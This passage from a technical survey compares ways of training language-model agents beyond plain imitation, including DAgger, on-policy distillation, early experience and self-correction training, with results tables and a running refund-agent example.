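$V$ is the expected total reward, $R$ is the most reward one attempt can earn, $n$ is the number of demonstrated trajectories and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could end up with. The formula does not include the number of steps, so with $R=1$, a million possible policies and $\delta=0.05$, about 1,400 demonstrations keep the shortfall below 0.10 whether the task takes 30 steps or 300. These figures only illustrate the formula, because a language model has far more than a million possible policies.

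The proof relies on the log loss, the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning. This loss is summed over each trajectory, so reducing it fits the trajectory as a whole. Foster and colleagues then consider the chance that the learner departs from the demonstrator at least once. This chance is the same whether the trajectories come from the demonstrator or the learner, because in both cases it is one minus the chance that the two agree throughout. Moving from the demonstrator's states to the learner's therefore adds no extra factor. A departure can reduce the total reward by at most $R$, however early it happens.

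The two results are compatible. With a 2% error rate per step, 45% of runs contain an error in the 30-step example, and 70% do at 60 steps. But under the conditions that Foster and colleagues set, the guarantee for a given number of demonstrations does not weaken as the task gets longer. To keep the share of faulty runs at 45% over 60 steps, the error rate per step has to fall to about 1%, which is possible because each longer demonstration contains more examples. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the possible policies, consulting the demonstrator during training cannot in general improve on learning from recorded demonstrations.

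If this bound applied fully to language model agents, covariate shift would be a weak reason to look beyond demonstrations. Agents meet two of its assumptions fairly well. First, many tasks end in a single pass or fail, which keeps the total reward bounded. If reward instead accumulates at every step, $R$ and the bound grow, but only in proportion to $T$. Second, agents use the same parameters to choose the action at every step. With separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with the length of the task.

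For agents, the demonstrator is usually not consistent, because a teacher model samples its actions. With a bounded reward, the shortfall still doesn't depend on the number of steps, but it shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

The assumption that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly is doubtful, since a student with 4 billion parameters probably can't do everything that a teacher with 30 billion does. Foster and colleagues show that the harm depends on the kind of misfit. If some policy the student can represent matches the teacher's whole trajectories closely enough, the guarantee still does not depend on $T$. If it is known only that the best available policy differs from the teacher on a small share of individual actions, a factor of $T$ can return, at least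 when the training loss counts mismatches.

Foster and colleagues trained models to imitate a simulated walker and an Atari player, and found that lengthening the episodes from 50 to 500 steps did not make the results noticeably worse. They also trained small transformers to close strings of brackets in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, longer strings led to worse results. They attribute this to the demonstrator's policy becoming more complex as the strings grew, and a measure based on the size of the policy's weights also rose. Long agent tasks seem closer to the bracket task, since fixing a large program usually involves more kinds of decision than fixing a small one.

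The theorem also covers only tasks drawn from the same distribution as the demonstrations, so it does not apply when the tools or the domain change. Even on familiar tasks, consulting the demonstrator can help for reasons other than task length. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the first action is very hard to copy but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner restricted to recorded demonstrations needs more of them as the first action gets more complicated, while one that can ask the demonstrator what to do after its own mistakes needs only a few episodes. They call the example somewhat contrived, but the refund agent faces a mild version of it if reading the carrier's delivery code is hard and recounting is easy.

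### Actions taken as evidence

A different problem arises if the demonstrator knows something the agent can't see. Suppose the shop's human staff have a second screen that shows whether each request was made within 30 days, and the transcripts don't include what it shows. Half of all requests are made within 30 days. The staff write "within 30 days" only when it is true, so a model trained on their transcripts learns that the phrase is always true when it appears.

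When deployed, the model has no second screen. It writes the phrase half the time, as a guess, and then continues as if a well-informed clerk had written it. Suppose the customer's next message suggests the lamp arrived months ago, and such hints are right 80% of the time. The chance that the request is in time should now be 20%, but the model still treats it as 100% and issues the refund.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes such cases as delusions, in which an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task. The paper proposes treating each action as an intervention once the agent has taken it. Writing "within 30 days" changes the conversation but not the delivery date, so the agent should learn about the date only from what it observes afterwards. One way to train this is with a counterfactual signal that shows what the demonstrator would have done in the agent's place.

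The problem arises only when a hidden factor affects both the demonstrator's actions and what happens later. When a teacher model gets the same prompt as its student, it sees nothing the student doesn't, and *Shaking the foundations* acknowledges that many domains may be largely unaffected. But a student that can't read the carrier's codes may have much the same problem when it imitates a teacher that can. Foster and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this situation, because the demonstrator's choice depends on something outside the learner's state. More demonstrations would only make the phrase look more reliable to the student. A preference pair that marks "within 30 days" as the better answer for one customer would not help much either, since the student still couldn't tell which customers it applied to.

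### Asking the demonstrator

One way to supply the missing states is to let the agent reach them and ask the demonstrator what to do there. This is the idea of Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. The demonstrator performs some tasks, and the developer trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. That policy attempts new tasks. The demonstrator may take over some of the steps, usually fewer in later rounds.
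3. For every state visited, the demonstrator gives the action it would take there.
4. The developer adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. After several rounds, the developer keeps the policy that performs best on validation tasks.

In the refund example, the agent counts from 1 March and gets 34 days. The demonstrator reads the conversation and answers "count again from 9 March". This answer becomes an ordinary target for supervised fine-tuning. The agent's mistake is part of the input, but the loss is not computed on it.

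Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart race on a floating track, a policy trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitator often got stuck against one. With DAgger, it eventually learned to get free. The benefit was smaller in a handwriting task, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. Only a small part of each input in that task depended on the model's previous output, so its mistakes changed its later states much less.

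*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) likewise credits interaction with letting a learner see states from its own distribution and learn to recover from mistakes. But interaction requires the demonstrator to be available throughout training and the agent to have somewhere safe to make its mistakes.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation also uses the student's own states, but the teacher scores what the student writes instead of proposing an action. A common form of the loss is

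$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_e(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where the student $\pi_\theta$ generates the states and $\pi_e$ is the teacher. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two give the same probabilities, and it is large when the student favours something that the teacher considers unlikely.

If we treat the refund agent's count as a single choice, the teacher might give the delivery date a probability of 0.95 and the order date 0.04, while the student gives them 0.3 and 0.6. If the student samples the delivery date, the update has a weight of $\log(0.95/0.3)\approx +1.15$. If it samples the order date, the weight is $\log(0.04/0.6)\approx -2.71$. The method therefore lowers the probability of bad actions without anyone having to assemble preference pairs.

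This method needs the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. It also depends on the teacher giving useful guidance after a mistake. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems, using as the teacher a frozen copy of the student that could see a worked solution. When the teacher continued an attempt that had already gone wrong, seeing the solution raised its success rate by 22.5 to 26 percentage points. But when asked whether an attempt was correct so far, it flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. Training did not reliably pass on the ability to correct errors, and teachers without the solution often produced equal or better students.

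### A comparison on software tasks

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on agents that fix bugs in real programs. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion. In the paper's DAgger method, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to take each turn, and the teacher is chosen less often as training goes on. The teacher also supplies a target action for every turn. In a simpler variant, the student starts and the teacher finishes.

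*On-policy Expert Corrections* uses a similar handover at a random turn, without telling the teacher that another model wrote the earlier steps.

The table shows the percentage of 466 tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported software bugs.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successes | 22.9 | 23.4 |
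| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and DAgger is the most relevant to the second premise. Both train on the teacher's good actions with the same kind of loss, but DAgger includes states that the student helped to create. DAgger's solve rate was 4.4 percentage points higher at the smaller model size and 6.4 points higher at the larger. The difference in states may not explain the whole gain, because the supervised baseline kept only trajectories that passed the tests, while DAgger took targets from every state visited. The GRPO result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning because that run used only 293 of the training tasks. The table has no results for preference training.

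Li and colleagues also measured the mismatch by letting each 4-billion-parameter student attempt 100 tasks and calculating its divergence from the teacher in the states the student reached. Under supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued on more of the teacher's trajectories. Under DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. So the shift does occur in practice, though the later rise is small compared with the initial drop.

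On-policy distillation barely beat supervised fine-tuning at the smaller size, even though it trained entirely in the student's states. Li and colleagues attribute this to a cold start, in which a weak student goes wrong so early that the teacher ends up scoring attempts that can no longer succeed. With about 3,000 training samples, distillation solved 13% of a 100-task subset, compared with 20% for DAgger. An agent seems to benefit most from training in its own states when it can still complete the task from them.

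### Early experience

Both methods need a teacher during training. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only recorded demonstrations and an environment where the agent can try actions, with no reward. At each state in a demonstration, the agent proposes a few actions that differ from the demonstrator's, carries them out and records what happens.

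They use these records in two ways. In *implicit world modelling*, the model first learns to predict the state that follows each action, then trains on the demonstrations as usual. The refund agent, for instance, would learn to predict what the date tool returns for the order date. In *self-reflection*, the model receives the results of the demonstrator's action and of its own alternatives, and explains in writing why the demonstrator's action was better. It then trains on the explanation followed by that action.

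The next table shows results on tasks outside the training distribution. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, with its own set of unfamiliar cases. BFCLv3 tests tool calls, and its unfamiliar cases have a missing function, a missing argument or a very long context. SearchQA tests question answering with a search tool. Results are success rates for ALFWorld and BFCLv3, and F1 scores for SearchQA, which measure overlap with the correct answer.

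| Environment and model | Supervised fine-tuning | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Llama 3B | 74.2 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen 7B | 64.1 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 8B | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| BFCLv3, Llama 3B | 5.3 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| BFCLv3, Qwen 7B | 7.6 | 12.9 | 8.3 |
| BFCLv3, Llama 8B | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| SearchQA, Llama 3B | 40.5 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA, Qwen 7B | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.2 |
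| SearchQA, Llama 8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 |

Every score improved, sometimes by more than on familiar tasks. For the 8-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, world modelling added 5.4 points on familiar cases and 14.8 on unfamiliar ones. The tool-calling results are much less encouraging. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen succeeded on 26.7% of familiar cases and 7.6% of unfamiliar ones, and the better of the two methods recovered only about five points of that gap.

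The agent also explores only one step away from the demonstrator's path. It sees the result of that step but gets no example of what to do next. Early experience therefore supplies less than DAgger does, and the agent learns more about the consequences of mistakes than about how to recover from them.

### States or comparisons

Zhang and colleagues also ran DPO on the same records, with the demonstrator's action as the better output and the agent's alternatives as the worse ones. This is direct evidence on preference training. The 8-billion-parameter model scored as follows on familiar tasks:

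| Training method | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| DPO | 53.1 | 82.8 |
| World modelling | 58.6 | 85.9 |
| Self-reflection | 58.2 | 85.2 |

DPO beat supervised fine-tuning but scored below world modelling and self-reflection. Its training collapsed within a few dozen steps, and the table reports scores from just before the collapse. World modelling is the clearer contrast with DPO because it never marks any action as worse, while self-reflection still compares actions in words. The written reasoning cannot fully explain self-reflection's gains, because explanations the model wrote without seeing any outcomes lowered the WebShop score to 25.0. Mislabelled pairs may have hurt DPO, since some of the agent's alternatives were probably good actions too. Better tuning might also have prevented the collapse.

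Results on mathematics suggest something similar. In *Beyond Trajectory Imitation*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model short strategy hints, kept one of its correct solutions to each problem, and trained it to give similar probabilities without the hint. Without the reinforcement learning part of their method, the model averaged 48.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 42.7 after supervised fine-tuning on an expert's solutions. The model learned from its own text, with no wrong solutions in the loss, but the hints and the different training loss could also explain some of the gain.

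Other evidence suggests that training on new states isn't always necessary. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) starts the model from the demonstrator's partial solutions and rewards it for producing a next step similar to the demonstrator's. This clearly outperformed supervised fine-tuning on hard mathematics problems, even though the model never had to continue from its own faulty step. Chen and Yuille's preference method also improved a retail agent using only the expert's states. However, Deng and colleagues' model writes its own reasoning before each step, so it does practise continuing from its own text at the level of single tokens.

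The second premise is therefore at least partly right, since agents go wrong in states that demonstrations leave out. But they may only need an example of a good action in those states, which a teacher can provide without any comparison. DAgger is the best evidence for this, because it changes the training states but keeps the supervised loss. The case for comparisons is stronger when no teacher can act well from the agent's bad states, because the developer then has little to train on except the agent's own better and worse attempts.

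## Teaching recovery from mistakes by demonstration

DAgger and on-policy distillation both need a teacher during training. Putting mistakes into the demonstrations takes fewer resources. Each demonstration then contains a wrong step, a remark identifying the error, and a correction. For the refund agent, a developer could take a correct conversation and insert a count of 34 days from 1 March. The next line would be "That was the order date, so I need to count again from delivery", followed by the correct count of 26 days.

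The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the same kind of masking that *SWE-Lego* uses, so the wrong step stays in the context but out of the loss. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\,\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens of a wrong first answer and 1 for the rest.

Without this mask, the model would learn the mistake along with the correction. At the step size used in the earlier calculation, training on one unmasked demonstration of the wrong count would raise the probability of that count from 0.6 to 0.74 and lower the probability of the right count from 0.3 to 0.18.

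Developers differ in what they mask. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) trains an agent to find evidence in long videos, using trajectories with deliberate detours into the wrong part of a video. It masks the moves into each detour but includes the moves back out in the loss. *SWE-Lego* masks errors except those that come from reproducing a bug or running tests, where failure is often expected. *PALADIN* (2025), which trains agents on failed tool calls, adds a second loss term for the text after each recovery tag.

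### Paired attempts

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) tested an early form of this idea. A model solves a problem, reads an instruction saying there might be an error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model has to work out for itself whether it made a mistake.

"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" built two kinds of supervised data from Gemini 1.5 Flash's attempts at MATH, a set of competition problems. One kind paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. The other followed STaR and kept only the sequences in which the model had corrected its own wrong answer. The paper also introduced SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method. The table gives percentages of test problems.

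| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Wrong–right and right–right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The model trained on wrong–right pairs gained 1.8 points from its second attempt, while the untrained model lost 11.2. Nearly all of that difference came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems changed this way fell by 12.2 points, while the share corrected rose by only 0.8. A model also trained on pairs of two right answers, added to discourage needless changes, never changed a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one.

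Kumar and colleagues give two causes. The first is distribution shift, since the pairs contain mistakes made by the original model and training changes which mistakes the model makes. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers and worse at correcting the ones it wrote itself. Results on code were similar. Training on pairs raised a model's success at repairing programs written by another model from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. When the model revised its own programs, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, whereas with SCoRe it rose by 12.2.

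The second cause is behaviour collapse, in which a model can do well on the training problems by giving its best answer first and then repeating it with few or no changes, without learning to correct mistakes. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts collapsed in the same way, so this problem is not specific to supervised fine-tuning.

SCoRe prevents the collapse in two stages. The first stage rewards the second attempt and uses a penalty to keep the first attempt close to the original model's, so the model can't succeed just by answering better the first time. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of $\alpha(r_2-r_1)$ to the second, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha=2$, the second attempt earns 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong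 one. Removing the first stage reduced the gain from self-correction from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus reduced it to 2.6.

This evidence compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and does not directly test preference training. The mathematics results are also weaker evidence than the final scores suggest, because SCoRe's second attempts beat those of the pair-trained model by 10.2 points, but its first attempts were already 7.6 points ahead. The code results are better evidence of learned correction, since SCoRe repaired 15.2% of problems and the pair-trained model 4.3%. When STaR replaced reinforcement learning in the second stage only, the mathematics model still gained 2.2 points from correction, although both of its attempts were less accurate. Supervised training on successful attempts therefore kept some of the effect after a first stage of reinforcement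 learning.

### Whose mistakes the model sees

If distribution shift is the problem, a developer might try to imitate the model's mistakes more closely. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They first studied the mistakes that models made after training on correct solutions, then wrote a program to generate similar ones, such as a missed carry. In the new training data, 80% of the solutions were correct throughout and 20% contained one to four injected errors. They followed each error with a fixed phrase admitting the mistake and then the correct step, and masked the loss on the error itself.

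Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five points. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for two of the models and not at all for the third. To see why, the researchers gave each trained model a partial solution that ended in an error and checked whether it flagged the error and then corrected it. Some errors were injected. Others came from the version of the same model trained only on correct solutions, so they were close to the mistakes the tested model would make.

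| Model and task | Admits injected errors | Admits natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between injected and natural errors lies in the context where the errors occur. On multiplication, they drew 10,000 injected errors for each natural one, and the natural error appeared among them token for token in at least 95% of cases for every model. Poor imitation of the errors therefore doesn't explain the drop, at least on that task.

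The difference between a slip and a wrong rule may help explain this. An injected error lands at a random step, often one the model would have gotten right, so the model can find the error by redoing the step. A natural error occurs at a step the model gets wrong, and it may make the same error when it checks. Qwen flagged 78% of its natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, and it repeated the same wrong step in a quarter of the cases it failed to correct. A refund agent that follows the wrong rule could likewise flag a mistake, count from the order date again and get the same 34 days.

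Wu and colleagues did not train these models with reinforcement learning, so their experiment shows a limit of training on injected errors but not that another method works better. It also leaves open whether supervised fine-tuning on the model's own mistakes would work.

In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried teaching recovery by demonstration to two reasoning models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. They sampled eight attempts at each of 3,000 mathematics problems, cut every failed attempt at its halfway point, and had the model write five new continuations from there. They trained on the continuations that reached the right answer, with the loss masked on the first half of the original attempt. For comparison, they ran rejection sampling fine-tuning, also on 6,000 trajectories.

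Models trained on recovery data scored 0.3 to 3.3 points higher than those trained with rejection sampling fine-tuning on all seven benchmarks, at both model sizes. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the smaller model scored 30.0% before training, 34.7% after rejection sampling fine-tuning and 37.5% after training on recoveries. Scores on coding benchmarks also rose, although all the training problems were mathematical.

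These gains are consistent, but they may not all come from learning to recover. Chen and colleagues did not check that the first half of a failed attempt contained an error, so some examples may be ordinary solutions with part of the text masked. Every recovery example also comes from a problem the model had failed at least once, whereas rejection sampling fine-tuning can fill its dataset with easier problems. Cutting attempts at three-quarters of their length instead of half should have included more errors, but it raised scores on only one benchmark and lowered them on five. The researchers suggest that attempts cut that late are often too flawed to correct.

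With 10,000 trajectories, the gap on AIME 2025 was much larger. Training on recovery data scored 43.3%, while rejection sampling fine-tuning scored 30.0%. But this recovery set included a second round, built from attempts in which the first recovery had failed. With first-round data alone, the score fell from 40.0% at 8,000 trajectories to 33.3% at 10,000, much like the drop from 35.3% to 30.0% under rejection sampling fine-tuning. Recoveries alone therefore did not prevent the decline, and the harder second-round cases seem to have mattered more. Combining 4,000 ordinary successes with 6,000 recoveries scored slightly higher on AIME 2025, at 43.5%.

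A model's mistakes also change as it learns. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training cycle in which a teacher takes over after an agent makes an error, and the cycle repeats as the agent improves. The training data therefore covers the agent's current mistakes, but the method again requires a teacher during training.

### Finding the mistake

Some failures to correct arise because the model lacks the knowledge, and others because it doesn't use knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates the two by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, then letting the model continue. The "blind spot" is

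$$1-\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in the model's own text})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{same error in the user's message})}.$$

A value of 0% means the model does equally well in both cases, and 100% means it never recovers from the error in its own text. The average across 14 models without special training in long reasoning was 64.5%.

Tsui attributes this to the training data. In several common datasets for supervised fine-tuning, the median example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 such reasoning traces, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The table shows the percentage of answers the model got right.

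| Type of problem | Error in user's message, before | Error in own text, before | Error in user's message, after | Error in own text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7 | 13.6 | 67.8 | 61.9 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 65.2 | 1.9 | 55.6 | 36.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 18.1 | 2.0 | 29.5 | 23.2 |

The model got much better at correcting errors in its own text. The change in the blind spot slightly overstates this improvement in the first two rows, because the model also got worse at correcting the user's errors. Over 98% of the traces were not mathematical, so the habit of correcting carried over to mathematics.

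Two Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on 600,000 reasoning traces showed an average reduction of 84.1%. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, beat Tsui's model on both kinds of mathematics, but it reached the right answer after only 46.2% of the trivial errors in its own text, compared with 61.9% for Tsui's model, which was trained on 5,306 traces. The amount of data also can't explain why Tsui's results look so much better than those of Wu and colleagues, because Wu and colleagues trained their models on about 100,000 injected errors.

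The kind of error in the test explains more. Tsui tested models on errors that someone had inserted or another model had made, and Wu and colleagues' models also did well on inserted errors. Such a test measures whether a model will correct a mistake it can detect. Appending the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models already had much of the necessary ability.

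Tsui's results on natural errors are far less encouraging. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. They had the knowledge to fix at least that share, and possibly more, because a model can fail to correct a user for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that a habit of saying "wait" would leave many of a model's real mistakes uncorrected. The refund agent, for example, might reconsider and still not know which date the policy uses.

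### Predicting a correction and making one

Qiu and Agarwal's audit of self-distillation also directly tests training on verified corrections. They took failed attempts by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had GPT-5.6-Sol mark an error in each, and cut the attempt there. Their teacher, given the worked solution and an instruction on how to repair the error, then wrote the rest. Qiu and Agarwal kept the corrections that reached the right answer and made sense without the solution. They trained the smaller model on corrections for 100 of the problems and the larger model on corrections for 82, computing no loss on the text containing the error.

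Three results for the version trained only on corrections show how much a model's ability to predict corrections can differ from its ability to solve problems. They are its average loss per token on corrections for problems outside the training set, its share of right answers when it continued from an error on those problems, and its average score on five mathematics competitions.

| Measure | 4B, before | 4B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
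|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen corrections | 0.414 | 0.361 | 0.418 | 0.385 |
| Right answers from an error (%) | 91.5 | 87.7 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| Competition average (%) | 60.4 | 53.2 | 62.5 | 60.1 |

The smaller model's lower loss means that its typical probability for the next token in a correction rose from about 66% to 70%. Although the model predicted corrections better, it recovered from errors less often and became worse at math overall.

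Exposure bias makes this possible, and so does averaging the loss with equal weight on every token. Suppose a correction has 40 tokens, and the first determines whether the refund agent questions its count. If that token has a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.7, the average loss is 0.42. If the first token's probability falls to 0.03 and the others rise to 0.75, the average loss falls to 0.37, even though the agent starts a correction less often.

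However, Qiu and Agarwal also gave the models the first 32 tokens of a correction. From there, the smaller model reached the right answer 91.0% of the time before training and 85.8% after it, so the problem must lie partly in how it continued a correction, not only in failing to start one.

The untrained 4-billion-parameter model could recover from 76 of the training errors and reach the right answer without help. Qiu and Agarwal trained one copy of the model on these recoveries and another on corrections of the same errors written with help, matching the length of the training text. The copy trained on the model's own recoveries averaged 59.5% on the competitions and scored 87.5% on the unseen errors, compared with 53.2% and 85.2% for the other copy. Training on the model's own recoveries thus did far less damage to its general ability, but it still didn't make the model better at recovering.

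The recovery results come from a small pilot, with only 25 test problems for the smaller model and 20 for the larger. The untrained models already solved most of these problems, which left little room for improvement. The loss of general ability is better supported, since it appeared on separate benchmarks at both sizes. The pilot also gives some evidence about how hard it is to find an error. Before any of this training, telling the models how to repair the mistake, without giving the answer, raised success from 91.5% to 96.5% for the smaller model and from 86.3% to 93.1% for the larger.

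### Explaining the mistake to an agent

Most of these experiments involve mathematics, where the model gets no new information between the mistake and the correction. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) worked with agents. Their student models attempted airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and shopping tasks from WebShop. An expert model with access to information such as the reference actions then reviewed every turn. For each incorrect turn, it wrote a critique explaining the mistake and gave an action to take instead.

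The researchers used the same student attempts and expert notes to train several versions of each student. One version learned the corrected action with the mistake removed from its context. The others had the mistake in their context, followed by a message that the action was wrong, and learned to produce the corrected action, the critique, or both. All versions also trained on the student's correct turns. The table shows success rates, in per cent, averaged over four students with roughly 2 to 31 billion parameters.

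| Training target for wrong turns | τ²-bench | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 40.7 |
| Corrected action, mistake removed | 51.1 | 51.3 |
| Corrected action, mistake shown | 52.7 | 52.2 |
| Critique only, mistake shown | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Critique and corrected action, mistake shown | 57.1 | 62.0 |

Showing the student the mistake as well as the corrected action raised scores by only about one point. Most of the further gain came from adding the critique, and the critique alone worked better than the correction alone for every student on both benchmarks. For the refund agent, the corrected action would be another call to the date tool, while the critique would be that the refund period starts on delivery, which applies to every later customer.

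Removing the expert's extra information lowered success on τ²-bench by an average of 7.5 points for the three smaller students. The largest student served as its own expert and still improved by 4.3 points on τ²-bench and 7.9 on WebShop, so the method does not always need a stronger teacher.

In these tests, nobody tells the trained agent about its mistakes, and Zeng and colleagues measure task completion rather than recovery from errors. The critiques may therefore work mainly by preventing mistakes. This could also partly explain why the results differ from Qiu and Agarwal's, since a broken shop rule is easier to state as a reusable lesson than an error in one algebra problem. Qiu and Agarwal's models also had much less room to improve.

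Corrections also do not always beat ordinary demonstrations. On τ²-bench, two of the three smaller students did better after imitating the expert's trajectories, scoring 50.4% and 53.8%, compared with 46.6% and 52.1% with critiques and corrections. On WebShop, however, students that imitated the expert scored only 15% to 19% because they kept searching for products until they ran out of turns.

None of these agents received preference training, but the same records could supply preference pairs. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) builds such pairs for what follows a wrong step. The better output corrects the step, and the worse one continues as the model would have if it had not noticed the error. After the refund agent wrongly counts "34 days", the better output would count again and the worse one would refuse the refund. Even after learning to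 prefer a recount, the agent would still need to know which date to use for it.

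## What out-of-distribution means for an agent

The refund agent has so far worked in a shop that never changes. It meets new customers, and its own mistakes put it in states that the demonstrations lack, but the tools and the refund policy stay as they were. A real shop would sooner or later replace its date tool, and the developer might want to reuse the agent for an airline. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort such changes into four shifts, which would affect the refund agent as follows:

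- The request shifts when customers write differently from those in the training data. One of them spends three paragraphs on moving house and asks in the last line whether it is too late to send the lamp back.
- The tools shift when the shop renames the tool that counts days, or keeps the name and changes what the tool does, so that it now counts only working days.
- The feedback shifts when the agent makes a familiar call and gets an unfamiliar reply, such as a blank, an error code or an instruction to use another tool.
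- The domain shifts when the agent moves to the airline and has to check whether a passenger cancelled within 24 hours of booking. The requests, tools and feedback are all new, although the agent still has to look up a record, count the time and decide.

When an image classifier mislabels a photograph unlike its training data, it gets only that label wrong, but when an agent misinterprets an unfamiliar input, the error affects its later steps. For example, if it misreads a customer's message as a request for an exchange, it will look up the wrong policy and reason from that.

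How an agent should respond also depends on what changed. If a date tool is renamed, the agent should take the same action under the new name, but if the tool keeps its name and starts counting working days, the agent should act differently. An agent that relies on tool names will tend to get both cases wrong, because it won't recognise the renamed tool and will keep using the altered one as before.

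### New instances, new task types and new environments

Researchers often report results on "unseen" tasks, but the word can mean several things. For the refund agent, an unseen task could be a new instance of the same task, such as another customer with another lamp. It could also be a new type of task in the same shop with the same tools, such as an exchange, or a task in a new environment, such as the airline.

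An agent can generalise well to unseen tasks in its training environment and still fail in a different one, so testing only in the training environment can overstate how well it generalises. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO on ALFWorld. The model reached a success rate of 70.0% on ALFWorld and 66.7% on its unseen tasks. On WebShop, however, it succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the untrained model, and its average score, which gives partial credit, fell from 23.1 to 13.2.

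The unseen ALFWorld tasks are mostly new instances of task types seen in training. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* that ALFWorld has six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and that its official test set holds out tasks within those types. ScienceWorld likewise holds out tasks within ten topics. Ferraz and colleagues applied ordinary supervised fine-tuning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. The fine-tuned model solved 94.1% of the unseen ALFWorld tasks.

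Zhang and colleagues' results on early experience came from the same test set. Early experience added seven points to a Qwen model of the same size, but that gain means less on a test that plain supervised fine-tuning can nearly solve, and it doesn't show that the agent can handle a new type of task. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different set-ups.

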